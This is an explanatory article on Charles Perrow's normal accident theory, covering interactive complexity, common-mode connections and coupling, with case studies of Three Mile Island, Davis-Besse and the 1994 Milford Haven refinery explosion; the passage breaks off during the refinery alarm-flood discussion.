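# Interactive complexity and common-mode connections in automated systems

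## What Perrow meant by complex interactions and common-mode connections

Interactive complexity is how much a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar ways that its operators cannot see or quickly understand. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*, which covers nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams and weapons. Perrow considered common-mode connections one of the main sources of interactive complexity. A common-mode connection is a part, supply, signal or piece of software that two or more functions depend on, so that one fault disturbs them all.

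Perrow was a sociologist of organisations who became interested in accidents in general after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and wrote *Normal Accidents* to try to supply one.

Perrow began by asking why several small failures, each with its own backup, sometimes combine into an accident. People who design dangerous plants know that things will fail. Failures can arise in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, or environment, which Perrow abbreviates as DEPOSE. Designers provide backups, buffers and alarms against the failures they expect, so a small failure with a backup should be only a nuisance.

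Perrow's first example in *Normal Accidents* is deliberately domestic. As Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* page retells it, someone has to get to an interview, but the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside the house, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike rules out the last way of getting there. Any one of these alone would have caused a ten-minute delay. In the book's 1999 edition, Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures combined, since people expect single failures and prepare for them with a spare key or a bus timetable.

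Perrow's earlier essay, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called this "negative synergy", in which minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand. It contrasted such accidents with "discrete" ones, in which one thing breaks and the backups cope. But the essay treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing. Most of the later book's analytical use comes from separating the two. Interactions determine whether anyone can understand a disturbance, and coupling determines how fast and how far it spreads.

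### Linear and complex interactions

Perrow calls one part's effect on another a linear interaction if it belongs to the expected sequence of production or maintenance, or if it is unplanned but easy to see. He calls the interaction complex if it belongs to an unfamiliar sequence, or to an unplanned and unexpected one, and is also "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible", in the definition quoted in a HuffPost review for software engineers.

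Perrow calls an interaction complex only if it is both out of sequence and obscure. If a crane's cable fails and the load falls on a boiler, the interaction is unplanned, but Perrow counts it as linear because the operator knows at once what will happen next. The operator also knew of the danger beforehand, which is why he usually steers around the boiler when he can.

Some complex interactions are unintended, meaning that nobody designed or knew of the link between the two parts. Others are intended but unfamiliar, because the link is used so rarely that operators and designers forget about it. Perrow's example of a forgotten link is a tap inside a reactor's containment building. A designer might well provide one, along with a way of setting the valves that feed it, because workers who clean there sometimes need demineralised water. *Book Review*, a detailed summary for a university course,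 recounts that service workers at one plant opened such a tap before the other valves were in their proper positions. This left an open path through the pipework, and radioactive gas came out of the tap into the building.

Either kind of link, unintended or forgotten, can leave operators unable to understand what is happening for what Perrow calls "some critical period of time". This is partly because they rely on instruments and can't see much of the process, which happens inside closed vessels and pipes. But Perrow adds that operators who do see the sign of a complex interaction often disbelieve it. The sign doesn't fit their understanding of the plant, either because the link was never intended or because it has been forgotten, though it was once known or at least shown in the drawings.

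*Book Review* describes how the disbelief develops. An operator facing ambiguous readings makes a tentative guess at what is wrong and acts on it. If the first few results agree with the guess, the operator forgets that it was a guess. Later readings that contradict it then seem mysterious, when they should count as evidence against it. Perrow found the same pattern at sea in what he calls "noncollision course collisions," in which two ships that would have passed safely turn and hit each other because someone on the bridge has a reasonable but false idea of where the other ship is going.

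### The properties that make interactions complex

Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, contrasts eight properties of complex systems with eight of linear ones, so a system can be called complex before it has an accident.

| Complex systems | Linear systems | The complex property in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Parts with no working relation stand so close that a leak, fire or blast in one reaches the other |
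| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One part, supply or signal serves several functions, and one fault disturbs them all |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Whole sections of a plant exchange heat, material or information, so trouble crosses from one to the next |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only particular materials, parts or specialists will do |
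| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | The output of a part comes back round to affect its input, sometimes by a route nobody intended |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Adjusting one setting shifts quantities that other controls also govern |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators infer what is happening from a reading of something else |
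| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers know that a process works without fully knowing why |

*Book Review* summarizes the sixth property as many control parameters with potential interactions. A control parameter is a quantity that operators or automatic controls must watch or set, such as a pressure or a valve position. An operator can easily manage ten parameters separately if they never affect one another, but has to think about combinations once they interact.

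Limited substitution is linked to complexity because it affects how well workers understand one another's jobs. Workers in linear systems tend to have less specialised jobs, so they can fill in for one another and are more likely to recognise an odd interaction. In a plant full of narrow specialists, there may be nobody who knows both of the parts that interact. A shortage of substitutes can also look like a lack of slack, and Perrow's list for coupling has a similar entry.

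Several of the properties often occur together. In a chemical plant that Perrow discusses, the start-up procedure required operators to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas feeding a furnace and to judge the effect from the temperature of the process gas at the outlet. The procedure's writers assumed that the outlet temperature depended directly on the fuel pressure. But when there was more fuel than the air supply could burn, the surplus passed unburned into a later section of the furnace and did not affect the outlet temperature. An operator who watched only that temperature could easily misjudge how far to reduce the pressure. So the information was indirect, and the engineers did not understand the process well enough to know when it would be misleading. After a catastrophic failure at the plant, an engineer there wrote that a system needing "superhuman operators" to keep it within safe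 limits needs modifying.

Many present-day systems contain learned components, of which engineers usually have only a limited understanding. Engineers fit the behaviour of these components to data instead of writing it out as rules. For example, a program may learn to recognise pedestrians by training on labelled camera images. Its makers can test how it responds to many inputs, but they cannot look up a rule that determines how it will respond to an input unlike the training data.

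### One heater, two functions

Perrow explains the common-mode connection with a heater in a chemical plant. Suppose the plant has a tank of gas that must stay warm and a reactor that produces more heat than it needs. The straightforward design gives the tank a heater and the reactor a cooler. If the heater breaks, the tank goes cold, and if the cooler breaks, the reactor gets hot, so an operator can trace each symptom to one machine.

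A thriftier designer uses a single unit to remove the reactor's surplus heat and warm the tank with it. This is good engineering because it saves fuel, and chemical plants routinely use waste heat from one stage to warm another.

If the heater fails, the tank becomes too cold for the process inside it. At the same time, the reactor becomes too hot because the heater no longer absorbs its excess heat. The operator sees a low temperature in one part of the plant and a high temperature in another, and has to work out that both have the same cause. Someone who treats them as two faults may use up the available minutes looking for a second fault that does not exist. *Book Review*, which gives the same example with a heat exchanger, attributes the operator's difficulty to the two sets of symptoms arriving intermingled.

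Suppose a separate heater and cooler each fail on one day in a thousand, independently of one another. Something is then broken on about two days in a thousand, and both machines fail on the same day only once in a million days. If a single unit that fails on one day in a thousand replaces them, the number of days with a failure falls by half. But each failure now stops both heating and cooling, so double failures are a thousand times more common. A designer who counts breakdowns will see an improvement, but the emergencies that remain will be harder for the operator to handle.

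The heater links two functions that do different things. A shared connection is a bigger problem when the two functions are supposed to be backups for each other, because having two helps only if they don't fail together. When a shared cause disables several parts that back each other up, engineers call it a common-cause failure. That term refers to the event, whereas the connection is part of the design and may do no harm for decades.

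A common-mode connection can also be as small as a shared message format. Perrow describes two false warnings of a missile attack, three days apart, at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. A device there sent a continuous test message to the command posts to confirm that the line was open. The test message used the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed, and the zero became a two. Bomber crews started their engines before NORAD, which could check its satellites and radar, established that the alarm was false. Its staff knew what they had told the device to send but had no monitor showing what it had actually sent. Afterwards, NORAD gave the test message its own format.

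Engineers know about common-mode connections and try to remove them, usually by adding equipment. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that potential common-mode failures come from adding complexity to designs, and that designers often add the complexity to prevent such failures. For example, a check valve between two tanks is meant to stop liquid from flowing backwards if the pressures reverse. They hardly ever do, so liquid flows through the valve in the normal direction for years while debris collects and the spring weakens. When the pressures do reverse, the valve may not close, or it may close and then fail to reopen.

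### A tanker on the Mississippi

A pipe connected the heater and the tank, and an engineer could find it on a drawing. Proximity can also link parts that have no working connection. Perrow's example is the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans.

The tanker grazed the top of a submerged wreck, and the crew felt a very slight jar. The wreck was only a foot or so too tall for the tanker to clear. Some charts had it in the wrong place, and its listed depth came from a time when the river was high.

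The cut in the hull happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room, and oil began to seep into the pump room. It probably moved slowly at first, but the warmth of the room thinned the oil, so it flowed faster and drew more in behind it. The pool rose until it reached a packing gland near the floor, which sealed the gap around a shaft passing through the wall to the engine room. Oil leaked through the seal, evaporated quickly in the heat and formed an explosive gas. Engine rooms always have sparks, so the gas exploded and the engine room burned.

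For several minutes nobody knew that there was a fire. When the crew found it, they fought it with water, perhaps without realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable droplets. Later a trained fire crew came aboard with the right equipment. They opened a door and met a series of explosions from three small gas cylinders just inside, which were nominally empty and waiting for exchange and had burst in the heat. The fire crew believed that the oil was still producing explosive gas, although by then it was not, so they shut the door and gave up on that part of the ship.

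Ordinary mistakes also played a part. Someone had tied a key fire door open, an escaping crew member left it that way, and the crew had only a vague idea of the layout of that part of the ship. These problems help explain why the accident lasted for hours, but not how cargo got into the engine room. Perrow's only explanation for that is that two unrelated subsystems were next to each other. He also doubts that a rule about where to store the cylinders would have helped. They were in a sensible place, and regulators would have had to guess where the next fire would be to choose a better one.

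### Tight coupling

Coupling is Perrow's second dimension. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a phrase quoted in *when accidents are normal*, an essay on the book. A disturbance in one item reaches the other before anybody can step in.

Perrow gives several signs of tight coupling. Processes in a tightly coupled system cannot wait until someone attends to them, as with a chemical reaction once it has begun. The steps come in a fixed order, and only one method leads to the end product. The system has little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Above all, designers must plan its buffers and substitutes in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise them when needed. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* page, a US government summary for people who work on patient safety, describes many health care organisations as complex in Perrow's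 sense, but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

Perrow plots interactions, from linear to complex, on one axis of a chart and coupling, from loose to tight, on the other.

Dams are tightly coupled and linear. When part of a dam gives way, people understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate that part, so other parts fail too. The post office is loosely coupled and linear. Universities are loosely coupled and complex. Unexpected interactions happen all the time and are even welcome, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse or delay a bad decision. Nuclear plants are tightly coupled and complex, and chemical plants and aircraft are similar. Perrow expects the kind of accident he studies to happen in these systems. Their operators need time to understand an unfamiliar disturbance but don't have it, and acting on a wrong guess may well make matters worse.

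The chart has no scale on either axis, and its positions are best read as informed judgements. Perrow hedges some of them, calling mining fairly loosely coupled and only a little more complex than linear. The positions can also change as technology changes. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow routes feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

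Systems in the dangerous corner of the chart are hard to manage because they need two conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for centralised control, because the process is fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Complex interactions call for decentralised control, because the operators nearest to a small, strange failure have the best chance of understanding it. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be both centralised and decentralised, and saw no clear way out short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

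Common-mode faults do not always spread into disaster, and Perrow found an example in the turn of the year 2000. Computers and embedded chips all over the world shared a defect in how they handled the date. Many failed, among them cash machines, card systems and power plants, but the failures did not spread. Perrow gave much of the credit to the repair work beforehand. He also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, and that his theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the loose relations between them. The evidence is somewhat weak, because so many people were watching for trouble that night. Still, it illustrates the difference between a shared defect, which makes simultaneous failures likely, and coupling, which determines whether those failures then feed on one another.

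### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow uses both dimensions to define a system accident, which he also calls a normal accident, as one that involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an anticipated order. Both kinds begin with something breaking, but they differ in whether the designers and properly trained operators could anticipate or comprehend what came next. Investigators decide that afterwards, so the boundary will always be somewhat open to argument.

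The Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan shows where Perrow draws the line between component failure accidents and system accidents. A safety committee had insisted on adding zirconium sheeting to the reactor as a precaution, and the addition never appeared on the blueprints. The flow of liquid sodium coolant tore a piece loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and part of the fuel melted. Although the accident was bizarre and a safety device started it, Perrow classes it as a component failure accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. It began when one badly secured part came off, and everyone in the industry knew that fuel overheats when it loses its coolant.

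Perrow applies the distinction just as strictly to the famous disasters. *Accidents, Normal* examines the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and counts none of them as a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every one. In the purest system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. The category is therefore much smaller than the book's reputation might suggest. When Perrow wrote, US nuclear operators were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that 90 per cent of these were incidents, confined to a single part or unit, and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. *Book Review* adds that, as far as anyone knows, accidents at US nuclear plants have harmed only people working on the site, and very few of those.

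Complexity is likewise a matter of degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, including the nuclear plant. Strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, and "complex system" is shorthand for a system with more complex interactions than most. *Book Review* gives the contrast as perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions against 99. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show that a system can be mostly linear and still have ten times the proportion of complex interactions that another has. Nor does "complex" mean sophisticated. Perrow treats the making of fighter aircraft as linear, though it is far from simple. Every system has some complex interactions, because every system has an environment, and a flood or a heatwave affects many parts at once.

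The word "normal" has caused the most misunderstanding. Perrow calls an accident normal if it follows from the character of the system, however rarely it happens: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He thought such accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems and concluded that society should not build the most dangerous of these systems, a conclusion that *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from safety engineering, criticizes as overly pessimistic. But he never claimed that such accidents were common. Catastrophes are rarer still, whatever kind of accident begins them, because they also require a large quantity of poison or explosive, the wrong wind or a spark, and people close by who have had no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have done the same harm, but each time some of the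 other conditions were missing.

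## Three Mile Island, 1979: small failures and misleading instruments

Perrow built his theory around an accident that began shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, in the second of Three Mile Island's two reactors, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, describes it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated, and Perrow wrote a paper for it on the organisational side of the accident.

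### How the reactor gets rid of its heat

A pressurised-water reactor has two separate loops of water. Pumps drive water in the primary loop through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300°C. This water then flows through steam generators, where it heats the secondary loop's water through the walls of thin tubes. The secondary water is at a lower pressure, so it boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The steam then condenses, and the feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators. If the feedwater stops, the primary loop can no longer shed its heat. Heat must still be removed after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving it off for days.

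The primary loop is connected to a tall tank called the pressuriser, which normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. Operators control the pressure of the whole loop by heating or cooling this steam, which also cushions the pipes against shocks. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to release some steam.

### The first thirteen seconds

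The trouble started in the polisher, which removes impurities from the feedwater. Perhaps a cupful of water leaked past a seal there, and according to Ohio University's *Book Review* this probably produced a false control signal that stopped the feedwater pumps. One operator testified that the polisher had been involved in two earlier shutdowns, and Perrow mentions a faulty check valve that the staff had noticed and failed to fix. A small leak in the cleaning equipment had cut off the reactor's normal means of losing heat, the kind of link that Perrow's list of properties calls interconnected subsystems.

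The turbine shut down and the emergency feedwater pumps started, as designed. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency pumps were running. But a valve was closed on each of the two pipes leading from them, so no water reached the steam generators. Staff had shut both valves for a routine test two days earlier and had not reopened them. Running the plant with those valves closed violated its licence, according to an article in Physics Today. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to find the valves and open them.

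This was a small common-cause failure, because one test had disabled two pipes that were meant to back each other up. It was also an ordinary slip. Operators told the commission that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they would expect to find one or two out of position at times.

Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor with steam generators that could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another, so the coupling here was unusually tight. The primary water heated up and expanded almost at once, and within seconds the rising pressure opened the relief valve. The reactor then shut itself down, and the pressure began to fall. The relief valve should have closed about thirteen seconds after the feedwater pumps stopped, but it stuck open, leaving a hole in the primary loop.

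The relief valve protected the primary loop against high pressure, but it also let the reactor keep running when only the turbine had shut down, which saved the owners expensive idle time. It was therefore a common-mode connection between the plant's convenient operation and its safety. Babcock & Wilcox later reduced its dependence on the valve by having the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. In *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*, Rosztoczy argues that designers have to identify every part with both an operating function and a safety function and make it reliable in both. He also suggests that the closed feedwater valves may have helped to cause the accident, which he says earlier writers had overlooked. The usual view is that they mattered little, except as a distraction.

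### A light that showed the command

The relief valve had stuck once before at this reactor, when the operators had no easy way of telling whether it was open. The plant's owners then installed an indicator light, but they chose a cheap design that showed the electrical signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. On 28 March the control system sent the signal to close, the light changed, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed.

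The light worked as designed, which is why *Accidents, Normal* describes the indications at Three Mile Island as correct but misleading. In Perrow's table this is indirect information, as in the false missile warnings at NORAD.

The operators could also check the valve by the temperature of the drain pipe beyond it. Steam escaping through the valve heats the pipe, so a hot pipe suggests an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe's temperature was no longer a reliable guide. The crew also read the temperature on a display as 230 degrees Fahrenheit, while the computer's printout, which was running about an hour late, gave 285. Perrow thinks the higher figure would have led them to act differently, and that they probably misread the display because a higher number did not fit what they already believed.

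### Why the operators cut back the emergency cooling

About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, pumps that force cold water into the primary loop. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, the crew shut off one of the pumps and throttled the other. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the system running.

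They did so because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The plant had no gauge for the water in the core, so operators judged the amount of coolant from the pressuriser level. This normally works well because the rest of the primary loop is full of liquid, with no steam, so water lost anywhere lowers the pressuriser level.

The water level in the pressuriser stops being a reliable guide to the amount of water in the system once water elsewhere in the loop begins to boil. As coolant escaped through the relief valve, the pressure dropped until pockets of steam, or voids, formed in the loop and pushed water up into the pressuriser. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loop holds 90 units of water and the pressuriser, which has room for 10, is half full, for a total of 95. Then 10 units escape, and steam takes up 12 units of space in the loop. The loop now has room for only 78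 of the remaining 85 units of water, so the other 7 must be in the pressuriser. Its level has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, although the system has lost more than a tenth of its water.

An operator who knew only that the level was high would have thought there was too much water. Operators had learned to dread a completely full pressuriser, which they called "going solid". Without the pressuriser's cushion of steam, a shock from a pump or valve could break a pipe. Going solid also kept a plant out of service for a long time. So the crew followed their training for a rising level and reduced the flow of water.

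The low pressure should have suggested a leak, but the high level suggested the opposite, and the crew had to act before they could tell which reading to trust. A Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed them for the accident still called the indicators' behavior "a mysterious performance". The crew's training had not prepared them for such a conflict. Perrow explains that nobody could rehearse every combination of failures, so the training covered accidents with one major cause, for which the designers had provided a backup. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, and at least one at the NRC, also feared that leaving the injection running in these circumstances would make the plant go solid.

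The pressuriser had several of the properties that Perrow associates with interactive complexity. This one tank set the pressure, absorbed shocks and served as the gauge for the coolant, so the steam voids disturbed functions that the operators thought of separately. The controls also interacted, because the water that cooled the core also filled the tank. One of the manufacturer's officials was reluctant to recommend a direct gauge in the core because he expected it to make other problems worse.

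### Two hours with the valve open

Most of the later clues were accurate readings that the crew explained away. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* recounts that after about 32 minutes, instruments measuring the temperature of the water leaving the core went above the top of their range, 700 degrees Fahrenheit. The crew attributed this to faulty instruments. Six minutes later, they turned off two pumps that had been clearing water from the floor of the reactor building for nearly half an hour. The water was coming from the primary loop, but the crew did not ask about the source of so much water.

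These guesses were understandable, because some of the instruments were faulty. The computer's printer had also jammed, and at one point its output ran an hour and a half behind events. So many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some of them off. The flood of alarms was even worse at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

The pumps that circulate the primary coolant began to shake as steam passed through them, and the crew shut them down to prevent damage. The last pump stopped about an hour and forty minutes into the accident. Without the flow, steam collected above the water, and the top of the core boiled dry. The zirconium around the fuel then reacted with the steam, which released hydrogen and more heat.

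About two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, someone who had just arrived realised that the relief valve might be open, and the crew closed a second valve behind it. By then about 32,000 gallons of coolant had escaped, roughly a third of the total. Perrow credits this newcomer with preventing a complete meltdown. He may have succeeded because he had not spent two hours fitting the evidence to an early guess, though a single case can't establish that.

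Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the confusion continued. That afternoon, hydrogen in the containment building caught fire, and the pressure there briefly reached about half of what the building was designed to withstand. An operator later testified, "we kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction". A Senate investigation found that at least one person at the plant drew the right conclusion from the pressure spike. A supervisor believed on the first morning that the core was badly damaged but told none of his colleagues. Others reached that view only one or two days later, or the following week.

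The full damage took years to discover. In his 1981 essay, Perrow wrote that the core had been damaged but had not melted. Twenty years later, in *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that more than half of the core had melted.

### Four failures, easy one at a time

Perrow counts four failures behind the accident: the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four were in place within thirteen seconds. Three of them had happened before, he says, and the fourth involved the light, a newly installed safety device. He argues that the crew could easily have handled any one of them but could not handle them all when they interacted.

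The first half of the claim holds up well, since each failure was manageable by itself. Emergency feedwater covers a loss of normal feedwater. The crew found the closed valves in eight minutes, even during an emergency. A stuck relief valve is harmless once someone shuts the valve behind it, and a light that shows only the command sent to a valve does no harm as long as the valve responds.

It is less clear that all four had to coincide. The stuck valve and the misleading light were enough to hide the leak, and the rising level in the pressuriser also misled the crew. The level rose because water was boiling in a loop with an open valve at the top, as would have happened in any reactor of this design with the same leak. So the interaction that deceived the crew arose partly from how sound equipment behaves in unusual conditions, which a count of broken parts leaves out.

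The second half of the claim, that the combination was incomprehensible, fits what happened in the control room. Even the experts who hurried to the plant were slow to understand it. But Perrow goes too far in *Accidents, Normal* when he writes that the designers had conceived of neither misleading steam voids nor a reaction between zirconium and water. Federal rules on emergency cooling had set limits on the zirconium reaction since 1974, and at least two engineers had described the effect of the voids in writing before the accident.

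### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor there. The introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) recounts that the primary loop heated up and the relief valve opened, then stayed open after the pressure had fallen. Like Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and its operators also cut back the high-pressure injection when they saw the pressuriser filling.

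Derivan then had what Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* calls an "ah-ha moment", and his crew isolated the valve before the core was damaged. Their task was easier in one respect, because the reactor was running at only about nine per cent of its capacity and had much less heat to lose. Still, the event is close to a natural experiment, because a different crew in a different control room made the same mistake with the same pump controls. That makes it hard to attribute the mistake at Three Mile Island to the failings of particular operators.

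Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. He came back worried about the early throttling of the injection and proposed warning every plant with similar equipment. His superior, Bert Dunn, pressed the matter thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow describes what followed. Only one engineer responded to Dunn's memo, and he had misunderstood it. The training department gave assurances that operators already knew not to throttle the injection during a leak, although the operators at Davis-Besse had just done so. The memo then went to the customer service division, which worried that the new advice might make plants go solid and interrupt their operation. Months later, one of the engineers met the responsible manager at a water cooler and asked about it. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer could not tell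 whether he meant the danger of throttling the injection or the danger of going solid. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

A second warning came from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was thinking of buying a similar reactor. He had worked out how a leak could mislead operators into cutting back the injection. The NRC received his report in November 1977 and did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

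These facts are the best support for the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially failures to communicate information, readily explain it. This matters a good deal for Perrow's theory, because Hopkins thinks the theory fits relatively few accidents and regards Three Mile Island as its exemplary case. Hopkins also thinks Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and points out that a management explanation does this equally well.

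Perrow had reason to worry about blame. The Kemeny commission criticised everyone involved but called the operators' actions the major cause. Consultants to the NRC concluded instead that the human errors resulted from inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training. The NRC's own summary, *Three Mile Island Accident*, cites a combination of faulty equipment, design problems and workers' errors.

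### What investigators find afterwards

Perrow's reply is that warnings are easy to recognise once an accident has shown which ones mattered. When he wrote his essay, utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no good system for analysing them. The customer service manager told the commission that communication had not failed, and that the memo had been a low priority compared with the work that new safety standards required of his office. Perrow believed him, and held that everyone at Babcock & Wilcox did a normal job and that the priority they gave the memo was wrong only in retrospect.

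Perrow applies the same reasoning to operators. If a crew departs from procedure and nothing goes wrong, no one records an error or corrects the procedure, but the same departure counts against the crew if an accident follows. For this reason, he calls most of the operator errors in such accidents "retrospective errors."

*Accidents, Normal* turns this into a general criticism of accident investigations. Investigators arrive after an accident, find conditions A and B, and blame them. Nobody visits the plants that had A and B but no accident. Such a visit might show that A and B cause an accident only when an unrecognised condition C is also present.

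The criticism applies to some of the evidence here. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants, and none of those failures led to an accident like this one. Operators of the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had not received Dunn's warning either, and their cores did not melt. Neither a stuck valve nor the lack of a warning was enough to melt a core, and an investigator who looked only at Three Mile Island could easily overestimate the importance of both.

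But Hopkins doesn't need them to be sufficient. An accident was preventable if removing any one condition would have stopped it. A lit match can't burn down a house with nothing flammable in it, but taking away the match still prevents the fire. The warning concerned the action that uncovered the core, so if the crew had received and followed it, they would probably have kept the core covered even without finding the open valve. Having 2,000 other reports on file doesn't entirely excuse the manufacturer either, because Dunn and his colleagues kept asking for an answer to his memo for months.

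Perrow argues more convincingly that the warning might not have worked, because advice on how to behave during a leak helps only operators who know they have one, and this crew did not. The instructions issued after the accident partly avoided this problem by telling operators to favour injection and accept the risk of going solid. But these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and experts revised them back towards the old ones. Engineers therefore had good reason to hesitate over the memo in 1978, but they should have answered it.

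Perrow's strictness about *Challenger* and Bhopal also weakens his case about Three Mile Island, because people made large, avoidable mistakes there too. The owners ran the plant in violation of its licence and tolerated a leaking relief valve for weeks, and the manufacturer mishandled a specific warning. Perrow writes that people at all levels of the operating company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he thought an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. That may be true of such plants in general, but it does not show that this accident was unavoidable.

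Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "unanticipated" in Perrow's definition of a system accident. The operators had not anticipated that a leak could raise the level in the pressuriser, and they had no good way to work it out in the time available. This was the most important interaction in the control room, and Michelson and Dunn had both anticipated it. Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, understood it more than a year before it misled the crew. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are too ill-defined to settle what the theory covers, and this is a fair example. Three Mile Island was a system accident if only the people in the control room count, but Perrow's definition also includes the designers, and on that reading Hopkins is right to exclude it. The interactions in the control room were complex on either reading.

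## The Milford Haven refinery explosion, 1994: too many parameters to watch

Fifteen years after Three Mile Island, two operators at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, faced 275 alarms in roughly the eleven minutes before an explosion. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more alarms arrive than operators can handle. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. It started with a simple fault, a shut valve that the control system showed as open.

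### Five hours from storm to explosion

An electrical storm crossed the refinery on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. The staff shut down that unit and, during the morning, others, but they kept the cracking unit running. A cracking unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, and a series of columns then separates the products.

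The storm had disturbed the flow into one of these columns, the debutaniser, which separates butane and similar light hydrocarbons from petrol. Liquid leaves the bottom of the column through a valve, which an automatic controller adjusts to keep the liquid level steady. When the flow into the column faltered, the level dropped and the controller correctly closed the valve. The valve should have reopened when the flow returned, but it stayed shut while the control system showed it as open.

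Liquid therefore kept entering the column but could not drain from the bottom. The column filled, and the pressure rose until relief valves opened and let the hydrocarbons into the flare system, which burns unwanted gas at the top of a tall stack. Gas bound for the flare first passes through the flare drum, where any liquid settles out. This drum also filled. The refinery had earlier changed the drum's pumping system to return recovered liquid to the process, and the new system could not remove liquid as fast as the old one.

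The liquid overflowed into the drum's outlet pipe, which normally carried only gas and had been weakened by corrosion. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. They formed a cloud that drifted about 110 metres before it ignited at 1.23 pm, about five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists inadequate maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and a modification the refinery made without assessing the possible consequences. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. By Perrow's strict standard, these avoidable mistakes probably rule out a pure system accident.

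The interaction was still complex for the operators. Anyone who knew the valve was shut could have predicted that the column would fill, but the display hid the valve's position, much as the relief-valve light had hidden the leak at Three Mile Island. But the coupling was much looser than in a reactor. The operators had hours to work out what was wrong and could have stopped the unit at any point, though the time did not help them much, partly because they spent so much of it on alarms.

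### Why each alarm made sense

The control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, about 87 per cent of them high priority. Shortly before the explosion, an alarm arrived about every 2.4 seconds, so even if the two operators split them evenly, each had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act on it. Pressing a button to acknowledge an alarm takes less time but does not change the state of the plant.

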